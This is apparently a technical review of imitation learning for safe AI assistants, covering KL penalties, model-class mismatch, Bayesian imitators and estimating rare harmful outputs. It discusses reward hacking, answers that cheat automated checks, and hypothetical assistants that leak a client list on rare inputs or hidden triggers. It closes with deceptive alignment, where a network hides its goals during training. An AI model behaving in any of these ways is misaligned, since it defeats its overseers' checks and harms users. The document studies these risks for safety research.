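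A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Both maximize a faulty score while staying close to something normal. The reader suggested measuring the divergence both token by token and on a summary of the whole conversation. But summarizing merges outcomes, which never increases a divergence, so the summary can't reveal more than the tokens do if the same base model supplies the probabilities for both. Summaries would help only if they were judged using another model that more accurately represents normal conversations.

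Other researchers have worked on the reward instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low estimates where it might be wrong. An agent that maximized this reward with no KL penalty moved far from the reference policy and still performed well, while one that maximized the ordinary reward model the same way learned to exploit its flaws, which is called reward hacking. The paper measured performance by how often the agent's answers beat human ones, so the result concerns average quality and can't rule out rare disasters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma such work tries to escape, in which a strong penalty holds the agent to the level of the reference policy and a weak one lets it exploit the reward's mistakes.

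The exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to rewards from an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. For any one task, cheating answers make up the same share of accepted answers in the optimal policy as in the base policy. So if the base policy is a learned imitator whose share of cheating answers is higher or lower than people's, the optimization doesn't correct the difference.

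The overall share of cheats among accepted answers can still rise steeply. Suppose the base model passes half of its attempts at easy tasks and cheats in 2% of those passes, and passes one in a thousand attempts at hard tasks and cheats in half of those passes. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, about 2% of all accepted answers are cheats. Strong optimization makes nearly every attempt pass, which raises the share to 26%. The share within each task stays the same, but hard tasks now contribute half of the passes.

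Some recent methods do not keep even that ratio. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. They prove that the best policy under this training can make common correct answers even more common, at the expense of equally good but rarer ones. Such training could therefore make a habit like the employee's occasional security warning rarer instead of preserving its frequency.

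### Whether developers still use the penalty

The theorem and its repair assume that developers hold the optimizer near a predictive model. By July 2025 this was no longer true of every leading recipe, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the version they published that month that all cutting-edge language models work this way.

According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), developers introduced the penalty because they worried about learned reward models, which are trained on the reference model's outputs and give unreliable scores to outputs very different from those. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used the penalty for this reason in 2022, and the reasoning models Kimi K1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 kept it in 2025. After a training recipe called DAPO appeared that year, developers gradually dropped the penalty because it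 held back performance.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a family of reasoning models, gives two reasons for dropping the penalty. The policy moved far from the reference model despite the penalty, and keeping a copy of the reference model in memory took more computation than it was worth. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that when a program can check the answer, there is no learned reward model to protect. That argument covers errors in a reward model's scores but not answers that pass the check by cheating. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero because its model is meant to learn behavior that the base model rarely produces.

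The evidence on performance is mixed. *APO* (2025) trained an image-reasoning model both with and without the penalty. Without it, the model's reasoning improved faster, but its scores were less stable and it did worse on general benchmarks, apparently because it forgot things it had known. The 2026 review of the penalty's history also cites ProRL, a project that found the penalty can help. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as standard for training on human preferences.

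Some developers use a similar-looking penalty that limits only the size of each update. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the divergence from the latest version of the policy instead of a fixed reference model. In its test with sparse rewards, training collapsed without this term. But many small updates can still add up to a large change. If the assistant raises its share of phone-call offers from 50% to 99% in 98 equal updates, each version diverges from the previous one by at most 0.001 nats per reply, while the final assistant diverges from the original by 0.64 nats per reply. The total can exceed the sum of the steps because, as before, the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

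Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that a policy usually stays near its base model even without a penalty, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence. They offer this as a reasonable modeling assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with Mistral's report of large divergence under a penalty. Even where the assumption holds, no one chose the limit that early stopping puts on divergence, and that limit tends to loosen as developers train for longer.

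## 2025 to 2026: when the demonstrator lies outside the learner's model class

The pessimistic imitator restrains an optimizer only if the demonstrator's exact policy is among its candidates. This assumption, called realizability, is also required for the horizon-free bound on ordinary cloning, and real assistants are unlikely to meet it.

One reason is that the learner may be too small to represent its demonstrator. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a small language model to copy a large one, as developers often do. Human demonstrators are even harder to represent. Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls it unreasonable to assume that a class of neural networks contains the policy of the human annotators who give feedback. Cohen and colleagues mention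 a list of every program, which might include the employee, but nobody could run an imitator that considers them all. Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable but may exclude her.

The demonstrator may also know things that the learner doesn't. Suppose half of the people who ask for a confidential file are impostors. The employee phones each of them, sends the file to the genuine ones and refuses the others. The calls don't appear in the mail, so all the requests look the same to the assistant. The assistant comes closest to her policy in squared Hellinger distance by sending the file half the time, which gives it to an impostor in one exchange out of four. Refusing everyone would keep the file from all impostors, but its squared distance from her policy is 1, compared with 0.59 for sending half the time. Sending half the time also minimizes expected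 log loss, and a larger archive wouldn't change that.

### The approximation ratio

When no candidate is right, the most a learner can hope for is to do about as well as the best one. Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a guarantee of the form

$$D_H^2(P,Q)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P,P^{\pi})+\varepsilon(n),$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of candidates, $P^\pi$ is the trajectory distribution of candidate $\pi$, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number $n$ of recorded trajectories grows. The factor $C$ is the approximation ratio. With unlimited data, it limits the learner's error divided by the error of the best candidate. Under realizability the best candidate has no error, so the ratio doesn't matter.

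For log loss, the ratio can be infinite. Suppose one candidate copies the employee perfectly except that it gives probability zero to Portuguese, which she uses in one exchange out of 10,000. Its squared distance from her is 0.0001. The only other candidate gives every possible reply some tiny probability but nearly always leaks the client list. A single Portuguese reply in the archive makes the first candidate's log loss infinite, so training selects the second. The chance that the archive contains such a reply is 63% with 10,000 recorded exchanges and 99% with 50,000, so more data makes training more likely to select the candidate that leaks.

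Developers can rule out this failure by giving every reply a minimum probability. A factor that grows with the horizon remains even then. Let a trajectory be an exchange in which the assistant writes 1,000 words (say four replies of 250), and let each word be a step. One exchange in 20,000 is in Portuguese. There are two candidates:

- The careful candidate behaves exactly like the employee, except that in Portuguese it gives each word she writes only $1/e$, or about 37%, of the probability she gives it. Its squared distance from her is 0.0001.
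- The leaky candidate writes perfect Portuguese and copies everything else, but it leaks the client list in 3% of exchanges. Its squared distance is 0.03, about 300 times as large.

The careful candidate loses 1,000 nats on each Portuguese exchange, or 0.05 nats averaged over all exchanges. The leaky candidate loses $-\log 0.97$, or 0.03 nats. Given several million exchanges, minimizing log loss almost certainly selects the leaky one. Log loss adds up the errors at every step of a bad exchange, while the Hellinger distance counts the exchange once.

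Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log loss behaves this way in general. If every candidate gives each action at least $1/W$ of the probability the employee gives it, the ratio is at most of order $H\log W/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor $H\log W$ is unavoidable even with unlimited data.

The factor $1/\delta$ comes from small archives. An archive of 1,000 exchanges has a 5% chance of containing a Portuguese one. If it does, the careful candidate's log loss is at least 1,000 nats, and minimizing log loss would favor even a rival that leaks in 60% of exchanges, whose loss is about 916 nats. A bound that holds 99% of the time has to cover this case.

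Splitting the archive removes the $1/\delta$. For 95% confidence, a developer would divide the archive into about eight parts, train a candidate on each of four, and use the other four to choose among the candidates with a more robust test. Removing the dependence on $W$ is harder because it requires mixing a little of the demonstrator's own probability into every candidate during training. This is possible when the demonstrator is a program that reports its probabilities, but not when it is the employee, who can't report hers.

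### What any learner can achieve

The robust test is the rho-estimator, which statisticians developed for data that fit none of the available models. For two candidates, let $x$ be the probability that the first gives to all the replies in an exchange, divided by the probability that the second gives them. The exchange then counts against the first candidate by

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

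which always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator adds up these numbers over the archive and picks the candidate whose worst total against any rival is smallest.

In the example, a Portuguese exchange counts 1 against the careful candidate instead of 1,000 nats. Each of the other exchanges counts 0.0076 against the leaky one. Over 20,000 exchanges, the totals are about 152 for the leaky candidate and 1 for the careful one, so the careful candidate wins.

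Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the rho-estimator has a constant ratio that does not depend on the horizon, and that it needs about as much data as log loss does under realizability. For a simpler version that is given the employee's probabilities, their proof gives a constant of about 22. The method is computationally impractical for a large class because it must compare candidates over whole trajectories and search for the worst rival to each.

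Training one step at a time can't achieve this. Rohatgi and colleagues consider learners that choose their rule for each step in order, knowing the demonstrator's exact rules only up to and including that step. For any such learner, they construct a problem on which it loses a factor of order $H$. The result covers any loss that is a sum over steps when each step has its own rule, and even forward training, in which the learner can query the demonstrator. However, the best candidate's error in their construction is $2^{-H}$. For 1,000 steps that is about $10^{-301}$, and a thousand times that is still negligible. The example shows that log loss can lose the factor at errors large enough to matter, but whether every step-by-step objective must do so is an open question.

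A better algorithm might look at whole trajectories and still be fast. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this for a simple kind of language model, in which the next word's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features of the text so far. Log loss is easy to minimize for these models, but a problem called learning parity with noise is an obstacle to such an algorithm. In this problem, someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits and reports, for many random strings, whether the number of ones at those positions is odd, but some of the reports are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no fast algorithm can distinguish these reports from coin flips.

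If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the ratio to $e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c>0$. This bound grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so it doesn't rule out a ratio like $\sqrt H$. The result also doesn't apply to learners with access to the demonstrator's probabilities. For a vocabulary of two words, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ steps at a time and reduces the ratio to about $H/K$. Its running time grows steeply with $K$. With 1,000 steps and blocks of ten, the running time is on the order of $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

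The table applies these results to a best-in-class squared error of 0.0001, a horizon of 1,000, unlimited data and $W=e$. It assumes that the employee never leaks the list and completes 2,500 exchanges a year. Unstated constants are set to 1.

| Learner | Ratio | Squared distance at most | Leaks the bound allows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in the class | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Rho-estimator, constant of 22 | 22 | 0.0022 | 5.5 |
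| Blocks of ten steps, two-word vocabulary | 100 | 0.01 | 25 |
| Log loss with a choice among finalists | 1,000 | 0.1 | 250 |
| Plain log loss, 95% confidence | 20,000 | 2 | no limit |

Even the bound in the first row allows a leak every four years, and no amount of data improves it. Under realizability, a developer can make the bound as low as she likes by collecting more data. When the demonstrator lies outside the model class, she also needs a class whose best model matches the demonstrator more closely, and a larger class needs more data.

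### When log loss is safe

Log loss avoids the factor of $H$ if some candidate is close to the employee in a stricter sense. By a result of Foster and colleagues, its squared Hellinger distance from her is at most of order

$$\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}+\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\chi^2(P\parallel P^{\pi}),\qquad \chi^2(P\parallel P^\pi)=\sum_\tau\frac{(P(\tau)-P^\pi(\tau))^2}{P^\pi(\tau)},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates. The order of the arguments matters. Dividing by the employee's probabilities gives the chi-squared that limits rare leaks, but here the division is by the candidate's. This version is large when the candidate gives far too little probability to something she does, and says little about what the candidate does and she doesn't.

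If the careful candidate gave each whole Portuguese exchange a hundredth of the demonstrator's probability, the chi-squared would be about 0.005. It actually gives each one a fraction $e^{-1000}$ of the demonstrator's probability, so the chi-squared is about $10^{430}$. A class therefore needs a candidate that is roughly right about the probability of whole exchanges, including rare ones, and not just within a modest factor at each word.

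### What answers from the demonstrator can buy

Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether learners that ask questions, other than step-by-step learners, can avoid the factor of $H$. Later work has mostly studied whether questions help a learner earn as much reward as the demonstrator, which is a different goal.

Li considers an informative kind of answer, in which the employee states, for any situation and reply, the total reward to expect if that reply is sent and she handles everything after it. Under realizability, the 2014 method AggreVaTe uses these valuations well. With 40 steps, a class of a billion policies and a permitted shortfall of a quarter of the maximum reward, it needs about half a million practice trajectories, ignoring constant factors.

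Li sketches a proof that, without realizability, the valuations may be of almost no help. Suppose the assistant can follow only one of a billion fixed scripts, and one of them is certain to win the client. After almost any other opening, the client ends with a yes-or-no question from a list too long to learn. The employee always knows the answer, but a script can only guess, so it wins half the time. If the assistant asks her how good an early move is, she always says she can still win from there, which doesn't help it find the right script. Finding that script takes on the order of a billion questions, to her or to a simulator.

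The best script in this construction earns exactly as much reward as the demonstrator, so the theorem rules out any general guarantee that measures the class's shortfall only in reward. The theorem does not show that recordings are useless, because its learner gets valuations but no recordings. Li notes that the best script departs from the demonstrator only in situations that following the script never produces. If so, a single recording of the demonstrator at work would reveal the best script.

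In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) study training one language model to imitate another. They treat a whole response as a single action, so errors can't build up over steps. The offline learner gets a fixed set of the expert's responses. The online learner writes its own responses and sees the probability the expert assigns to each. The usual online method, on-policy distillation, minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the expert.

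The first experiments tested the realizable case on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning turned a base model into an expert, which a fresh copy of the base model then learned to imitate. Offline training matched the expert, and online training was neither more accurate nor faster. When the offline student instead learned from a much stronger model, which solves over 95% of a set of school mathematics problems, it fell well short of its teacher. This fits the paper's view that mismatch, more than horizon, explains the gap, although the stronger teacher also differs from the first in other ways.

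Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on what the student can learn. Suppose the expert solves nearly every problem with a shortcut that is too hard for the student, and uses a plain method in one answer out of 10,000. A set of 1,000 recorded answers probably doesn't include the plain method. An online student can try the plain method itself and see that the expert gives it some probability. The student could then solve every problem even though its distribution over answers barely overlaps with the expert's. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard bounds on the distance between the two distributions as too pessimistic about reward.

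The guarantee for the online learner requires the expert's signal to agree with the true reward, or to differ from it only in ways that the student's class can't realize. This condition fails if the student can write something harmful that the signal rates highly. The method also needs the expert's probability for text that the expert didn't write, which a human can't supply.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents OVI, a learner that uses answers a person can give. OVI acts in the environment without seeing rewards and asks the demonstrator what she would do in the situations it reaches. Its policy class need not contain her policy, but it needs a class of value functions that contains hers, $v(h_t,a)$, which is the expected reward if reply $a$ follows history $h_t$ and she writes all later replies. This can be a much weaker requirement. For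 example, if she chooses among 500 equally good greetings by some complicated habit, representing her policy requires learning the habit, but her value function gives every greeting the same value.

OVI relies on an identity for the shortfall in reward:

$$V(\pi^D)-V(\pi^I)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi^D(a\mid h_t)-\pi^I(a\mid h_t)\big)\,v(h_t,a)\Big].$$

Because $v$ is unknown, the learner looks for a policy that keeps each term small for every value function in its class. The average is over the learner's own histories, which change with its policy, so OVI learns one step at a time, as in forward training.

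The number of questions it needs is of order

$$\frac{H^5\,R^4\,\log|\mathcal A|\,\log(|\mathcal V|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $\mathcal V$ is the class of value functions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. With ten steps, ten possible replies, $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a last logarithm of 20, that is 46 billion questions. The theorem's contribution is to identify what the learner has to be able to represent, and the number is far from practical.

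The result depends on the learner being able to ask the demonstrator what to do. Viano and colleagues prove that with only recordings and no stronger assumptions, the data the learner needs must grow with the number of situations or with the complexity of the class of possible demonstrators. Some popular methods that learn a value function from recordings can fail even with unlimited data. A model class that contains the true reward function is also not enough, even if the learner can ask.

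OVI was tested in simulated control tasks with a demonstrator network 64 units wide and smaller learner networks. It earned more reward than cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method called SPOIL, and its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the demonstrator. SPOIL, which Moulin and colleagues introduced in 2025, also doesn't assume that the demonstrator's policy is in the learner's class. But according to Viano and colleagues, its value class has to contain the value function of every policy the learner produces during training. This requirement restricts the environment itself, so a developer can't always meet it by choosing a larger class.

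If OVI's class contains the employee's value function for "no leak this year," the assistant's chance of a leak is at most hers plus $\varepsilon$, as in the second-order guarantee of 2025. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to one in a million multiplies the number of questions by $10^{20}$. As with DAgger, the assistant would write to real clients while it learned.

### A posterior with no true model

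Bayes' rule can be applied even when no candidate matches the demonstrator, and the resulting weights don't show that the true candidate is missing. In Cohen and colleagues' imitator, each answer from the demonstrator changes the log odds between two false candidates, on average, by the difference between their forward KL divergences from the demonstrator. Weight therefore accumulates on the candidate with the smaller divergence in the situations where the imitator asks for an answer, even if that candidate is far from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator gives an answer to which every candidate assigns zero probability, the update is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

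The theorems about this imitator all depend on the weight of the true policy, so none of them applies here. The veto can still prevent a leak, as long as the top set keeps one false candidate that never leaks the list.

Cohen and colleagues leave the analysis of approximate realizability to others, but they conjecture that if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the learner's model class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too. They don't prove this or define "best."

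Suppose the careful and leaky candidates are the only two and start with equal weights. Suppose also that $\alpha$, which sets the size of the top set, is $10^{-14}$, as in the travel-agency experiment. In ordinary exchanges the candidates disagree only about the leak, so the imitator asks in 3% of exchanges, and each answer slightly favors the careful candidate. The leaky candidate drops out of the top set after about 1,060 answers, or 35,000 exchanges.

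There is an 83% chance that a Portuguese client writes before then. In that exchange the candidates disagree at every word, so the imitator constantly asks the demonstrator, and each answer lowers the careful candidate's log weight by one nat. After at most about 65 answers, the careful candidate drops out of the top set. Only the leaky candidate is left, so there is no more disagreement and the imitator never asks again. From then on, it leaks the client list in 3% of exchanges.

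The careful candidate, which never leaks, is the best approximation here by Hellinger distance or total variation, so the conjecture is false under either measure. The conjecture could still hold if "best" means the smallest forward KL, but by that measure the leaky candidate is best.

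## Do the guarantees hold for trained neural networks?

In the Portuguese example, the imitator went wrong even though it had an explicit list of candidates and updated their weights exactly. A company that trains a neural network has no such list, only one large set of numbers, the network's parameters, which training has adjusted in small steps to lower the log loss. The theorems assume that the learner reaches the lowest log loss its class allows, that the class of candidates is known and has a prior over it, that the learner can consult its posterior, and that the demonstrations are independent. These assumptions may not hold for a trained network.

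### The lowest loss

Training can stall at a point where no small adjustment helps, even though much better settings exist elsewhere. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares networks trained with a standard optimizer to a Bayesian theory of the same networks. The two agree only if the training runs that got stuck are discarded. A developer can also train several times and keep the best run, but still won't know how far that run is from the optimum.

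For cloning, the proof of Foster and colleagues' bound requires only a policy that fits the archive at least as well as the employee's own policy does, not the policy with the lowest loss in the class. A large network can often fit the archive that well, if necessary by memorizing it. But a network that can memorize the archive belongs to an enormous class, and the bound gets weaker as the class grows.

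### The class and its prior

A network with finitely many parameters, each stored in finitely many bits, can represent only finitely many policies. The distribution from which developers draw the starting parameters serves as a prior over these policies. So the class is known and has a prior, but the cloning bound requires a discouraging amount of data. Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about 31 million parameters. At 32 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 690 million, and the bound then requires nearly 140 billion recorded exchanges to bring the squared Hellinger distance down to 0.01.

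Counting parameter settings is crude because many of them produce the same behavior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance that random starting parameters behave like a trained network. For Pythia 31M, the chance of matching the trained model to within 0.01 nats of KL divergence is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This is equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, slightly more than it takes to store the parameters. Their method tends to underestimate the probability, so the true number of bits may be lower, but the estimate doesn't improve on counting.

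If the employee's policy had a prior weight this small, the Bayesian imitator's theorem would give an upper bound on the number of questions with more than 1.4 billion digits. Real networks learn from far less data than such bounds require. A popular explanation is that simple functions take up much more of the parameter space than complicated ones, and that training finds each function with probability roughly proportional to the space it occupies. If so, training resembles Bayesian inference, and the theorems about Bayesian learners might apply to trained networks.

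### Does training sample from a posterior?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, uses a random part of the data at each step, so its path is noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that training would become Bayesian sampling if this noise never changed and were equally strong in every direction. SGD would then eventually visit each setting of the network's weights with probability proportional to $e^{-C/T}$, where $C$ is the training cost and $T$ is a temperature that depends on the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) finds that SGD with a constant, suitably chosen step size approximates Bayesian inference.

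*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) tested the idea on a range of networks and datasets. It compared how often SGD finds a given function that fits the training data with how often random parameters express that function, given that they fit the data. The two probabilities correlate strongly, but they still differ in ways that depend on the training settings. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) concludes that SGD settles into a tempered posterior, restricted by which solutions it can reach. Tempering rescales the evidence. At a temperature of 2, for example, 10 nats of evidence against a leaky candidate count as only 5, so the odds against it fall from 22,000:1 to about 150:1.

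Scherlis and Belrose think real networks probably don't sample from the Bayesian posterior. SGD with added noise would in principle sample from it, but only after an unrealistically long time, and ordinary SGD gets the probabilities wrong within each region of low loss. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the prior.

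Even if this weaker claim were true, the mail assistant could still leak the client list. The archive rules out networks that leak it in ordinary exchanges, but doesn't change the relative probabilities of networks that differ only in situations the archive doesn't contain. If 1% of the remaining probability belongs to networks that would leak in such a situation, the company has a 1% chance of deploying one. A Bayesian imitator with the same posterior would consider both kinds of network, detect that they disagree, and ask the employee. A trained network can't detect the disagreement because it is a single sample from the posterior, with no other candidates to compare against.

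### Networks that update as they read

A network trained on sequences from many sources can also act like a Bayesian while its parameters stay fixed. To get the lowest log loss, it must infer from the beginning of each sequence which source probably produced it and weight its predictions accordingly.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by training networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. They prove that the networks converge to a version of Solomonoff's predictor if they can represent it and training can find it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. For a simpler family of sources, an optimal Bayesian predictor can be computed, and their largest networks matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Fan describes similar results by Reuter and colleagues, whose networks often came close to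 standard Bayesian methods on synthetic and real data.

Large language models do worse on stricter tests. If the examples in a prompt have no meaningful order, a true Bayesian's prediction doesn't depend on how they are ordered. If a Bayesian continues a text using its own predictions, its later predictions must also equal its present one on average. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that reordering the examples can change a language model's predictions and that tests of the averaging property can fail, so present models are not exact Bayesian predictors. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that even networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction usually satisfy the order condition only approximately. For networks that choose actions, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning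 A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) notes that a common design can't be tested directly for the averaging property, and it introduces two variants that can.

The 2025 paper on language models argues that these failures may do little harm, because a model's total log loss can stay close to a Bayesian's despite them. This argument concerns forward KL and, as with the other forward KL bounds, a total of 0.01 nats allows a 1% chance of a leak that the Bayesian would never cause.

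Being close to a Bayesian learner also carries a risk. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that LLMs approximate an idealized Bayesian predictor. If it is right, real models may contain counterparts of the twins in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which copy the employee until something new happens, and an optimizer could find them.

### Independent demonstrations

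The cloning bound assumes that the $n$ recorded trajectories are independent, but the employee's exchanges are not, because she reuses templates, remembers clients and copies her own earlier solutions. If she pasted one paragraph into a hundred replies, the archive contains a hundred copies of a single decision.

The proof can accommodate this if every candidate predicts each exchange from all the earlier mail. The same multiplication then works one exchange at a time, and it limits the sum of the squared distances between the assistant's predictions and the employee's behavior, given the mail that came before. This limit covers only the circumstances in the archive, so to apply it to next year's mail, the company has to assume that next year will be similar. The company also needs a class of networks that can take in years of correspondence, because a network that reads only the current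 exchange can't represent an employee who remembers earlier ones.

The Bayesian imitator doesn't need independence, since its candidates are policies over the whole history. It asks the demonstrator about new circumstances, which is why engineers have tried to give trained networks a similar ability.

### Asking when networks disagree

Their methods replace the posterior with a warning signal that is easier to compute. SafeDAgger (2017) trains a second network to predict when the learner will depart from the demonstrator, and hands control to the demonstrator when it does. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several networks on the same data and treats large differences among their actions as a sign of uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger (2021) combines such differences with a learned estimate of how likely the robot is to complete its task, and adjusts its thresholds to keep the frequency of human interventions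 near a set limit.

An error predictor learns from recorded errors, so it has no examples of a kind of error that has never occurred. An ensemble doesn't need examples of errors, but its members can all make the same mistake. Suppose the employee sends documents to regular clients on request, but would refuse if one letter of the client's address had changed, because that suggests an impostor. The archive contains no requests from altered addresses. Every member of the ensemble learns to send regular clients their documents, which fits all the data and is simpler than her real rule. Training from different random starting points changes the members' parameters, but it adds no evidence about altered addresses.

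The more closely training resembles posterior sampling, the easier it is to calculate how often this happens. Suppose that, among networks that fit the archive, 99% of the probability belongs to those that ignore the changed letter. Five independently trained networks would then all ignore it about 95% of the time. A 95% chance that at least one responds to it would require about 300 networks, or about three million if only one network in a million would respond. The Bayesian imitator in the travel-agency experiment kept any candidate with more than about $10^{-14}$ of the weight, and no one can train enough networks to match that.

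The selective imitator of Goel and colleagues needs few validators because it chooses ones that work against every surviving policy, rather than relying on whichever networks training produces. In their lunar-lander test, however, they had to replace that step with a shortcut.

### Testing for behavior that has never occurred

If asking is unreliable, the company can test the assistant before deploying it. Suppose the assistant leaks the list with probability $q$ in each test exchange, independently. The chance of $n$ exchanges without a leak is $(1-q)^n$, or about $e^{-qn}$. This falls below 5% when $qn$ exceeds 3, so the 95% limit on $q$ after $n$ clean exchanges is about $3/n$, as it was for the employee's years without a leak. For 30,000 clean exchanges, the limit is one in 10,000, which still allows a leak every four years. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean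 exchanges. If the company finds a leak and retrains the assistant to remove it, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate smaller probabilities from fewer runs. It looks at the chance that a particular token is a model's top choice on a random input. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to distinguish any of these probabilities from zero.

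One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. Its main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

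Importance sampling has to find an input that causes the rare output, though, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The extrapolation method never returned zero in these tests, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps of one in ten. Its estimates are less biased but more erratic from token to token. For a leak, overestimating is safer than underestimating, and the extrapolation method scores best under rules that penalize underestimates heavily.

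All of this concerns single tokens in models of one to four layers. Wu and Hilton note that developers could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behavior they worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu describe work closer to that behavior by Angell and colleagues (2026), who make a model deliberately unsafe, sample whole harmful answers to a fixed prompt, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

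Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and extrapolated from ordinary tests. For each test query, they measured the probability that it draws out a harmful output, even when none appears. They found that for the largest of these probabilities, $p$, the value of $-\log p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the following example, the developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the others.

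| Queries | $-\log p$ for the worst query | Chance that it causes a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no leak, but the forecast for 100,000 queries is alarming. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell curve. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, and the test queries always came from the same distribution as the later ones.

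Both approaches fail on an assistant that leaks only on a specific trigger. Its chance of leaking is practically zero on every test query, so the ten highest values, from which the forecast extrapolates, contain no sign of the trigger. A search over inputs finds the trigger only by luck. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of a catastrophe on an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment. By the likelihood-ratio argument, if every real input is at most a million times as likely in deployment as in the wide distribution, then guaranteeing a deployment rate below one in a thousand requires showing that the rate on the wide distribution is below one in a billion.

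### A network with goals of its own

Such triggers matter most to people who worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a network predicts well during training because it pursues some other goal and expects to act on it later. A malign hypothesis in a Bayesian learner is one candidate among many, but a deceptively aligned network would be the whole deployed system. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued that deceptive alignment might happen, without claiming that it was likely.

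Cohen and Hutter answer this argument and five others in their November 2025 *AI Magazine* article defending the imitation of humans. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, so the argument has to be modified to apply to imitators. They set out a modified version and make two objections to it. First, the goal-directed part of the network would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect its parameters, and that it will later act in the world. Predicting a person doesn't require these beliefs, since a part that treated the world as ending with each computation would predict just as well.

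Second, such a part could not prevent training from changing it. The network must also contain a part that works out what the human would do, and the deceptive part only needs to approve that answer every time. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should repurpose the deceptive part's parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both images and music, then gets worse at music when it is trained only on images. They hedge this objection because it depends on the network's architecture and gets more complicated when the two parts share parameters.

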